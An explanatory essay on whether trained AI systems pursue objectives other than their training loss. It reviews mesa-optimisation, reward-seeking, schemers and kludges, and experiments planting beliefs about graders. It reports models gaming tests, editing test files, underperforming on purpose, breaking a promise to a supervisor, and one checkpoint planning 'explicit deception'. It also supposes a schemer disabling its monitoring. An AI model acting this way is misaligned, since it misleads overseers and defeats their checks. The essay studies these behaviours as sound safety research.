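A system can act as if it had an objective that appears nowhere in its loss. Training adjusts a network only to match its dataset, so training a model to forecast umbrella sales did not push it to keep the shop's costs down, however useful its forecasts are. But the finished network has no dataset to match when it runs. If the data record the moves of strong chess players, a network that goes on matching such players in new positions has to choose strong moves, even though its loss measured only how well it matched the data.

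The objective also plays a different part in a solver than in a trained policy. A route planner works out travel times whenever somebody uses it. If road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 9, it picks B, and if roadworks raise B to 12, it picks A. A policy trained during a year when B was always faster may have learned only "take B", and it would keep taking B after the roadworks began. Powell's advice is reliable for the route planner, which still uses its objective when it chooses a road, but less reliable for the policy, even though the developer built both to save time.

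Powell's own scheme does not clearly separate models from decision systems, because one of its four classes of policy covers every function used in machine learning, including neural networks. A language model trained with reinforcement learning fits that class, since its tokens are decisions and the grader supplies $C$. Yet in *The 7 levels of AI*, an overview revised in March 2026, Powell still categorises language models under supervised learning and says they cannot make decisions.

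### Forecasts about neural networks

The claim about the formula is separate from several other claims in the same essay. Powell wrote that language models do not reason, that nobody can solve a shortest-path problem with a neural network, and that neural networks will never be able to run a robot fleet, however long developers train them. When ChatGPT first appeared, Powell asked it for directions to the airport, and it listed turns between streets that did not connect.

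The forecast about shortest paths was wrong. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes a GPT-like model trained from scratch only on next-token prediction. Each example contained a map of points joined by weighted links, a solver's written working, and the path with the lowest total weight. The model learned to solve maps it had never seen, but only when the working in its training data was long-winded and inefficient. Training can also fail on larger maps. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses earlier experiments on one family of maps, in which fewer than 20% of training runs succeeded once a map had more than 40 points.

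The evidence on robots is less decisive. Amazon announced in 2025 that an AI model called DeepFleet would coordinate its one million robots and make their travel 10% more efficient. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), tests only whether neural networks can predict the robots' movements over the next 60 seconds. The best of four designs estimated the share of time lost to congestion with an error of 3.4%. Planning is the stated purpose of the work, but the paper does not test it. On a smaller scale, Public Impact Analytics Science's *Preparing AI for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) describes fine-tuned language models that reach a nearly optimal policy from a few demonstrations.

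OpenAI's models now solve open mathematical problems, which is hard to explain as mimicry. Powell has partly changed position. The top level of Powell's scheme used to be creativity, reasoning and judgement, which Powell considered beyond any computer, but it is now language models combined with optimisation tools. Powell still maintains that machines will never set goals. Whether the point about the formula is true doesn't depend on whether neural networks can do the things Powell doubted.

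### Objectives that happened to score well

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. Designers optimised the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't optimise anything. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue food, friendship and comfort instead, and sometimes decide not to have children.

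Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call an optimiser produced by training a mesa-optimiser. Its internal objective is the mesa-objective, and the training objective is the base objective. A mesa-objective is a learned objective in the strictest sense, because the system uses it to choose outputs or plans. An observer can also infer a goal from behaviour alone, but this is so easy that it works even for a bottle cap, whose goal could be described as behaving like a bottle cap.

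Assume, as they do for simplicity, that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy for its own objective. Then

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training selects the parameters $\theta$ by how well the policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$. The system's internal objective, or mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$, affects that score only through the policy. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions throughout training therefore result in the same score.

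In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent's behaviour in training is then equally consistent with the goals "reach the door" and "reach something red". If developers later put the agent in mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects.

The number of candidate objectives grows quickly with the number of distinguishing features. Suppose the training doors differ from everything else in four ways: they are red, tall and rectangular, and they have handles. An agent might look for any one of these features or any combination of them, so 15 possible objectives would all earn full reward. Adding mazes with blue doors rules out the eight that require red and leaves seven. With ten such features, there would be 1,023 candidates at the start.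 These counts do not show how probable each objective is, and a network may find some much easier to learn than others.

Better data would not always help. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with a reward whenever the lamp lights up. The ten-second delay between press and reward would show anyone studying the record that the lamp earns the reward. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on will both press as often as they can, so they receive identical rewards and training does not favour either.

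A stand-in may even have an advantage over the real objective, because it can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. In the same way, a cleaning robot might learn to collect as much dust as possible, which works well until it starts collecting the soil from a potted plant.

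### When training produces a planner

Much of this argument depends on whether training produces internal search at all. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which variety favours it. Training has a total of $P$ units of selection to spend on $N$ situations that each need a different policy. It can tune the behaviour for each situation, or it can spend $f(x)$ units on building a search that contributes $x$ units in every situation. The best choice is

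$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Take $P = 10{,}000$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$.

| Situations | From tuning, per situation | From internal search, per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

With ten situations, the system relies almost entirely on habits. When there are a thousand, tuning alone would supply only 10 units for each, so building a planner is worthwhile.

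In 2019 this was theory, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found an agent that had learned to plan. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and has no built-in planning procedure. The researchers found representations of future moves inside its network, watched plans form, and showed that altering a plan changed what the agent did. Extra computing time before a move also improved its play.

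However, success at a task that seems to need planning does not show that a system searches. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a network that predicts shortest paths by comparing distances between its learned representations of the links. A network that does search need not have one stable goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough for a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. They show that a learned objective can differ from the training objective, but do not estimate how often this happens.

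### Reward as a force that shapes habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the common textbook description of a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise its reward. Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward for its own sake as their main goal. He also thinks people should not read reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, because in practice reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

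The update rule of REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, illustrates the second claim:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $R$ is the reward that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ is again the step size. Suppose a robot picks up a piece of litter with probability 0.5, and a single parameter sets the log-odds. The slope is then 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a reward of 1 raises the parameter by 0.05 and a reward of 2 raises it by 0.1. The reward scales the change and is not used again. In the usual set-up, the network never receives it as an input. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a restatement of Turner's argument, compares the process to breeding only from dogs that sit on command, which produces dogs that sit even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

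Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains the litter robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, and the robot later learns what the button does. Turner expects that the robot wouldn't press the button even if it could, because its training strengthened computations about litter and none about the button, and because a robot that cares about litter can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons.

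Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as litter in the bin. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

This is a good argument that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but a weaker argument that it's unlikely. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* goes too far in arguing that a model won't learn to pursue reward because it never sees reward. People work for things they will never see, such as their reputation after death. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about graders and reinforcement learning, and can guess how somebody will score its answer.

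Several researchers disputed the prediction in comments on Turner's essay. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour pursuing reward. That advantage exists only where what the grader rewards differs from what the task requires, but Lukas Finnveden pointed out that with human feedback the two nearly always differ a little, because an agent can gain slightly by considering what the evaluator will like. Steve Byrnes answered that other pressures in training may outweigh a slight advantage. A capable agent that already cares about the task might also avoid experiences that would teach it to care about reward.

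### Systems that plan with a model of the world

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly, without a separate model for predicting the results of the agent's actions. REINFORCE is one, and so is PPO, which developers have often used on language models. According to the essay, Turner had also not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it does for today's chatbots and coding agents.

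The limit matters because a planner can choose actions by the reward it predicts. Suppose the litter robot predicts the result of each possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If it predicts 1 for picking up litter and 10 for pressing the button, it will press the button, even if it has never done so before. Jacob Cannell objected in a comment on the essay that an agent able to foresee how reward would change it can also foresee the reward, and should pursue it unless something else outweighs it. Turner replied that an agent might still avoid the reward, as people avoid a vice they expect to become a habit.

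Even a planner of this sort pursues its prediction of reward, which may be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues note that training a model to predict reward doesn't fully determine what it predicts outside its training data. A robot with no experience of the button might predict a reward of 0 for it, and a maze agent's reward model might assign the reward to red things. Chess is easier because the program can be given the rules for winning and check them whenever its search reaches the end of a game, so you can tell the program's aim from the formula, as Powell says you should be able to.

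The choice of algorithm also doesn't determine whether a system plans. The Sokoban agent learned to plan under model-free training, the kind of training Turner's note covers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* shows that the agent's plans guide its moves, but it could make the same plans whether its goal was to put boxes on targets or to get reward.

### Tendencies that cause their own selection

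Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety at Redwood Research, combine these ideas in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The model breaks a system down into "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second AI model that judges the answer. The causes run roughly as follows:

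$$\text{pattern} \rightarrow \text{actions} \rightarrow \text{tests passed} + \text{model's score} \rightarrow \text{reward} \rightarrow \text{influence in deployment} \rightarrow \text{later consequences}$$

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of them faulty, and the reward model gives up to 5 points.

| Behaviour | Tests passed | Model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a correct program | 9 | 4 | 13 |
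| Add a special case for the faulty test, unnoticed | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Add a special case for the faulty test, noticed | 10 | 1 | 11 |

If the reward model fails to detect the trick, training strengthens whatever led the agent to use it, and the motive the developer intended is no longer the best adapted to training. We can predict how well any other motive would do by locating its aim on the chain and checking whether pursuing that aim also raises the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that can do as well as possible.

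**Fitness-seekers** aim at being selected, or at something just before it on the chain. The best-known example is the reward-seeker, which chooses actions according to what it believes its grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes some close relatives. One cares about the reward for a whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action, the discounted sum of later rewards:

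$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, the two behave identically. A third relative wants to keep its influence after deployment, even at the cost of reward now. Developers could try to tell it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the system control over its own training in a sealed environment. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum. A system that wants to be deployed should decline, since accepting might get it withdrawn. The obvious weakness, which Redwood Research acknowledges, is that the system may not believe the offer.

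**Schemers** pursue something they can get only after being selected for deployment, such as long-term power, so they earn reward in order to be selected. Hubinger and colleagues had described much the same possibility in 2019, calling it deceptive alignment.

**Kludges** are bundles of narrower motives that together earn a high reward, for example special-casing tests when writing code and flattering users in conversation. They are the closest of the three to Turner's picture of an agent shaped by past rewards.

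A perfect example of each would behave identically in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by Mallen, stresses that they could act very differently in deployment. A schemer might disable its monitoring when it gets the chance, while a kludge would probably keep behaving much as it did in training.

### What the model brings from pretraining

Selection works on whatever tendencies a system already has, and a coding agent gets its first ones from imitating text. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process loosely to updating a probability, with the starting tendencies as the prior. Suppose each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its average reward. One motive is to complete the task and the other is to please the grader, which rewards the wrong thing in 5% of cases. Completing the task then earns 0.95 on average and pleasing the grader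 earns 1, so the odds of the second against the first after $n$ rounds are

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.95}\right)^n$$

If pleasing the grader starts with 1% of the influence, its share grows to 1.7% after 10 rounds, about half after 90 and 99.7% after 200. Real training is far messier, but this calculation shows why the prior can dominate early in reinforcement learning and matter much less after many rounds.

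Other features of training could make schemers more or less likely. A preference for simple solutions favours one general goal over a long list of habits. A preference for fast solutions counts against schemers, because they have to work out that reward serves some distant purpose. Redwood Research suggests that this extra step might fade if training never requires it. One reason to expect schemers is that there are many possible long-term goals, and any of them could produce one. A commenter on the original essay objects that such counting proves nothing without an account of what neural networks tend to learn.

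Another commenter doubts that the model fits current practice, because developers now shape motives partly with text, for instance by training a model on documents about how it should behave. The reply under the essay is that this is also selection, by a more complicated route. That may be true, but the model can then be used to describe any behaviour as the result of some motive, as an observer can do with the bottle cap, so its predictions depend heavily on the assumed prior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a larger gap. The model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as it reflects on them, which Mallen thinks could turn out to be the main influence, and it barely covers what systems might pick up from one another.

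### When the grader and the developer disagree

The faulty test can distinguish these views if the coding agent knows that the developer wants a correct program but believes that the grader will reward it for passing every test, including the faulty one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) creates this kind of conflict by changing what models believe about their graders. The table shows what we would expect under each view.

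| View | What the agent does | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Powell, if the agent is a fitted model | Writes the code that best matches its training data | The loss |
| Powell, if it is a decision system with the reward as its objective | Passes the faulty test | The reward formula |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Passes it if the learned objective is "all tests pass", and leaves it failing if the objective is "the program works" | An internal objective that the training record may not reveal |
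| Turner | Repeats what past rewards strengthened, which may include special-casing, but does not chase reward as such | The history of reinforcement |
| Behavioural selection: reward-seeker | Passes it wherever it expects the grader to reward this | Its beliefs about the grader |
| Behavioural selection: schemer | Passes it while that helps it to be deployed, then follows its own goal | Its long-term goal |
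| Behavioural selection: kludge | Passes it if the task resembles those where such tricks paid off | Similarity to training |
| Behavioural selection: strong prior for doing what the developer wants | Leaves it failing and may report the mistake | How far reinforcement learning has outweighed pretraining |

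## What have experiments shown about the objectives trained systems pursue?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two older experiments as cases of right outputs for the wrong reasons. In both, the trained systems scored well but had learned something other than what their developers wanted.

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described an agent that played a video game and earned a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before. Collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level were different objectives, but they had earned the same score in training because the coin was always in the same place, as with the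 red doors in the maze.

In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 10 of 1,000 from hospital B. A system that recognises only the hospital would give every patient at A a risk of 0.30 and every patient at B a risk of 0.01.

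| Measure | Same risk for everyone | Hospital only |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.431 | 0.333 |
| Chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, both hospitals together | 50% | 78% |
| The same chance within one hospital | 50% | 50% |

(Ties count as half.) The second system is perfectly calibrated on these images and looks fairly good at ranking patients, but it has learned nothing about lungs, so it would be useless at a third hospital.

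Moving the coin or testing at a new hospital exposes these mistakes. Neither method works well on a reward-seeker, because it will try to work out what the new test rewards. Training on more varied examples may not help either. If the system correctly guesses what the grader wants in each example, it gets full reward, so training doesn't correct it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

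Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, therefore kept the task the same and changed what models believed about the grader. They measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depended on those beliefs.

The obvious way to change a model's belief about what will be rewarded is to put a statement in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In one test, a user asked a copy of OpenAI's o3 model, saved partway through training, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model may recognise such a hint as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a case where GPT-5.5 did so and wrote code in the style that users preferred. It may have done this out of loyalty to users or because it guessed that the real testers wanted it.

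The team instead planted beliefs by training, in five steps:

1. Choose two styles of code that work equally well, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents describing a world where the grader prefers single quotation marks, and as many where OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They include news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model to predict the text of both sets.
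4. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each uses single quotation marks.

The documents describe only what people or graders prefer. They never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might then simply imitate that behaviour.

Let $f$ be one style and $\neg f$ the other, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing authority. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of answers in style $f$ from the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers $\neg f$, then

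$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with the other authority.

Percentages can hide large changes near 0% and 100%, so the paper also compares log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \log\frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}$$

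An increase from 50% to 59% and an increase from 90% to 99% are both 9 percentage points. In log-odds, the first is 0.36 and the second is 2.40, because the odds multiply by about 1.4 in the first case and by 11 in the second.

The experiment needs the second authority. In early trials, the team planted a belief about only one authority at a time, and models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority it was. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Likewise, a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it as well, and adopt the style to please them. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences rules out that explanation.

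### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed only to improve capability. The authorities they compared were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three choices of style and two directions, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

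All three gaps involving the grader widened from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed less. The widening was clearest on short Python problems and on tasks that involved a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises, and the team doesn't know why.

The flat lines show that the late checkpoints had not become more responsive to every authority. They don't rule out that the model had always favoured the grader and that later versions were better at recalling the planted documents while they worked. Better recall would widen the grader gaps but leave the gap between users and leadership flat, because the model favoured neither. The team examined recall, longer reasoning and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none adequately accounted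 for the rise. The trend still comes from a single training run of one family of models.

### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In this task the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a program. To get the necessary access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the program only by breaking its promise.

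One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

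The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so a new belief about the grader did not make an honest model dishonest. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. That copy kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. For this checkpoint, beliefs about what the grader rewarded mattered far more than beliefs about what the developer wanted, whichever of them favoured honesty.

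Both copies of the early checkpoint, however, broke the promise much less often than it had before the extra training. The team suspects that training on thousands of documents about honesty made the subject more prominent, whatever the documents said about the grader.

A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The model's willingness to falsify them depended only slightly on its beliefs about the grader at the early checkpoint, but heavily at the late one. In some cases the reasoning was explicit. One copy of the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any deception as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and planned what it called "explicit deception". The team chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way.

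These checkpoints had no safety training, and their rates do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. But the results show that reinforcement learning for capability can produce a model whose honesty depends on whether it predicts that honesty will earn a high score.

### Checks on models with known aims

To test the method on models with known aims, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was trained to please the grader, another to please users and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps for each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on one of the style choices.

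The method did less well with the version that pleased users. On three of the other sets of tasks combined with style choices, this version's average gap slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that in separate tests this version had learned its aim least well of the three. Its gap had still shifted towards users from the original model's, so the weak result may be due more to the training than to the measurement.

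Redwood Research provided a more independent test with two open models it had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. The table gives the average gap in favour of the grader for one style choice, whether to build a list in a single expression or in a loop.

| Model | Before training that rewarded cheating | After |
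|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research also had the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. It is more telling that the planted documents never mentioned test files. If the models had learned only to edit test files, there would be no reason for a belief that graders like lists to matter more than it did before.

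Each rate comes from a single trained copy, so the results could be noisy. When the team repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their contents, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more.

### Approval as an end or as a means

The gap is the same whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Models with the second motive would include the schemers in the behavioural selection model. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first motive a better description of current models, but accepts that the results fit both.

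It suggests changing a different belief. Suppose two copies of a model both believe that the grader likes single quotation marks. One also believes that a low score will lead developers to retrain it, and the other believes that scores have no later effect. A model that simply wants approval should behave the same in both cases, while one that is protecting a long-term goal should care about the score much more in the first. But researchers would have to guess the long-term goal in order to plant a belief that threatened it.

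Planted beliefs can also have side effects. Apollo Research tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its knowledge if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed, but its reasoning showed that it believed the removal had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. Someone who looked only at the scores could have wrongly concluded that it was underperforming on purpose.

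A broader concern is that extra training might undo part of a model's safety training, making the altered copy behave badly in ways the original would not. Comparing two altered copies helps, since both have had the same amount of extra training. The team did not run the direct check, which would be to compare the original and altered models on a broad range of unrelated tasks. Finding no effect would also be hard to interpret, because models that could recite a planted fact when asked often failed to recall it during harder tasks.

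### Does cheating show that a model wants reward?

In December 2025, seven months before these results, Turner responded to people who took the spread of reward hacking as proof that his 2022 essay was wrong. He argued that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In one, a model finds an unintended solution to its task, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. In the other, it pursues the reward signal itself and would abandon the task if it could raise the signal some other way. Nearly all the cheating people had observed was of the first kind, but his essay was about the second.

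Turner pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards opportunities to rewrite its own reward function. Claude rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials. He also argued that reasoning such as "to get a higher reward, I should do X" is ambiguous, because a model with some other aim might write the same sentence. Researchers therefore needed better tests of why models act as they do.

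Turner has given up one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that a system would form its main goals before it knew what reward was, as children come to love their friends before learning about the brain. But a language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

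The later experiment is the better test he asked for. It shows that changing a model's belief about the grader changes what the model does, without relying on what the model writes about its motives. It also weakens the idea that cheating models have learned only isolated tricks, since training gpt-oss-120b to cheat made it more sensitive to graders' preferences in general.

It does not refute his main prediction. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it acts on beliefs about what any grader or monitor rewards, which is much broader than pursuing the signal for its own sake. No model in these tests had the chance to collect reward without doing the task, as the litter robot could by pressing its button. A model whose goal is to "solve the task", and which treats the grader as the authority on what counts as solved, could produce every result described so far. Such a model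 would still be a problem for developers, since it broke its promise to a supervisor, but it would have no obvious reason to seize control of the machine that issues the rewards.

### Awareness of graders in other models

Developers' reports suggest that models other than o3 also think about graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be scored. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour but called the trend worth watching. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of this reasoning in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

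Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It reports significant rates of awareness of grading, which the model did not always put into words. This awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. Digital Applied (2026), citing the card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was exploiting it.

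Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects the model's behaviour by suppressing the matching pattern of internal activity. The model's training reward fell, so the awareness had been helping it to score. But according to Digital Applied, the suppression changed how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged, and not the code itself. That is a much milder effect than breaking a promise. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic reduced the model's awareness of a grader, whereas the o3 experiment gave models a new belief about what the grader wanted, which conflicted with the developer's wishes.

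A model's awareness of its grader is weaker evidence about its objectives than a change in its behaviour. It can think about the grader and then ignore it, or act to satisfy a grader without mentioning one. On tests designed to tempt them, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a November study of models rewarded for misbehaviour, is designed to distinguish these cases. In its test, a user claims to be one of the assistant's graders and makes a request. A second model then reads the assistant's private reasoning and records whether it mentions the grader, whether it treats the grader's wishes as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a trick.

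The last possibility matters for every experiment in this field. OpenAI warns that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. Planting beliefs through training avoids the most obvious hints that a model is being tested, but a more capable model might one day recognise those beliefs as planted.

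### Why variety in training might matter

A model could earn high reward without thinking about graders, by learning a suitable habit for each kind of task. Training might still favour reward-seeking because guessing what the grader wants is useful in any task, while a habit learned from fixing web pages may not help with tax calculations. Researchers have explored this idea in toy models.

Suppose training covers $n$ kinds of task. The model reasons about its grader in a share $p$ of its attempts, and those attempts earn $g$ more reward on average than the others. If a single parameter $z$ sets the log-odds of $p$, and the pressure from different tasks adds up, then

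$$\frac{dz}{dt} = n\,p(1-p)\,g$$

This is the earlier slope for cheating, multiplied by the number of kinds of task. The advantage $g$ shrinks as the model learns good habits for each task. If it starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero over 50 units of time, the share of attempts that end up reasoning about the grader is as follows.

| Kinds of task | If the share starts at 1% | If the share starts at 0.1% |
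|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 10% |
| 200 | over 99% | over 99% |

With few kinds of task, the habits catch up before reward-seeking has spread. With many, reward-seeking becomes dominant, and the change is abrupt. If reward-seeking starts with one-tenth the share, it needs about ten times as many kinds of task to become dominant. If real training worked this way, adding new kinds of task could produce a reward-seeker with little warning.

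The result depends on the generous assumptions that reasoning about the grader carries over perfectly from one task to another and that habits do not carry over at all. Real skills such as arithmetic carry over well without involving graders, which would shrink reward-seeking's advantage. Reward-seeking may also need those skills to succeed. The o3 run does not settle the question, because nobody trained a second o3 on fewer kinds of task. Small models would make a better test, since researchers could vary the number of tasks and measure how well each way of thinking carries over.

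### Recovering what a reward favours

Researchers can also study the reward itself, which is often another neural network that nobody can read directly. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco that tries to describe such a reward in plain language. It approximates the reward $r$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a few simpler scores, in the simplest case as a weighted sum:

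$$r(x,y) \approx w_1\,o_1(x,y) + w_2\,o_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k\,o_k(x,y)$$

Each objective $o_i$ measures something a person can understand, such as how concise the response is. The method adds objectives one at a time. It finds prompts where the current objectives predict the reward badly, and shows a language model how the responses to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. The language model proposes objectives that might explain the change, and the method picks the one that most reduces the prediction error. It keeps that objective only if several other models score responses on it consistently from its description and the score follows a smooth trend during training.

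To test a list of objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on it and divided that model's average score on the original reward by the score of a model trained on the original reward. The ratio consistently exceeded 90%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an untrained model may already score well above zero and because different objectives can lead to similar scores, as in the coin example. Human participants also saw a response from the original model and chose the most similar of four alternatives. They picked the one from Obj-Disco's model 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the best rival method and 21% for a model with no such training.

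In one run on a public reward model meant to encourage helpful conversation, Obj-Disco found that the model rewarded specific practical advice (with a weight of 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Over 34 runs, the method found some undesirable objective 59% of the time. A fixed list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance did so 44% of the time, and asking a language model to suggest objectives never did. A single run of Obj-Disco would therefore miss such objectives about 41% of the time, but three independent runs would all miss them only about 7% of the time.

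A list like this describes what training rewards, but a model trained on that reward might have learned any of several objectives. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), another November study, examines how the reward relates to the learned objective by controlling the grader's mistakes. It trains two small open models to answer factual questions. An answer earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. Some graders are language models that see no answer key. For others, the researchers copy a grader's verdicts and edit them, so they know exactly where the errors are.

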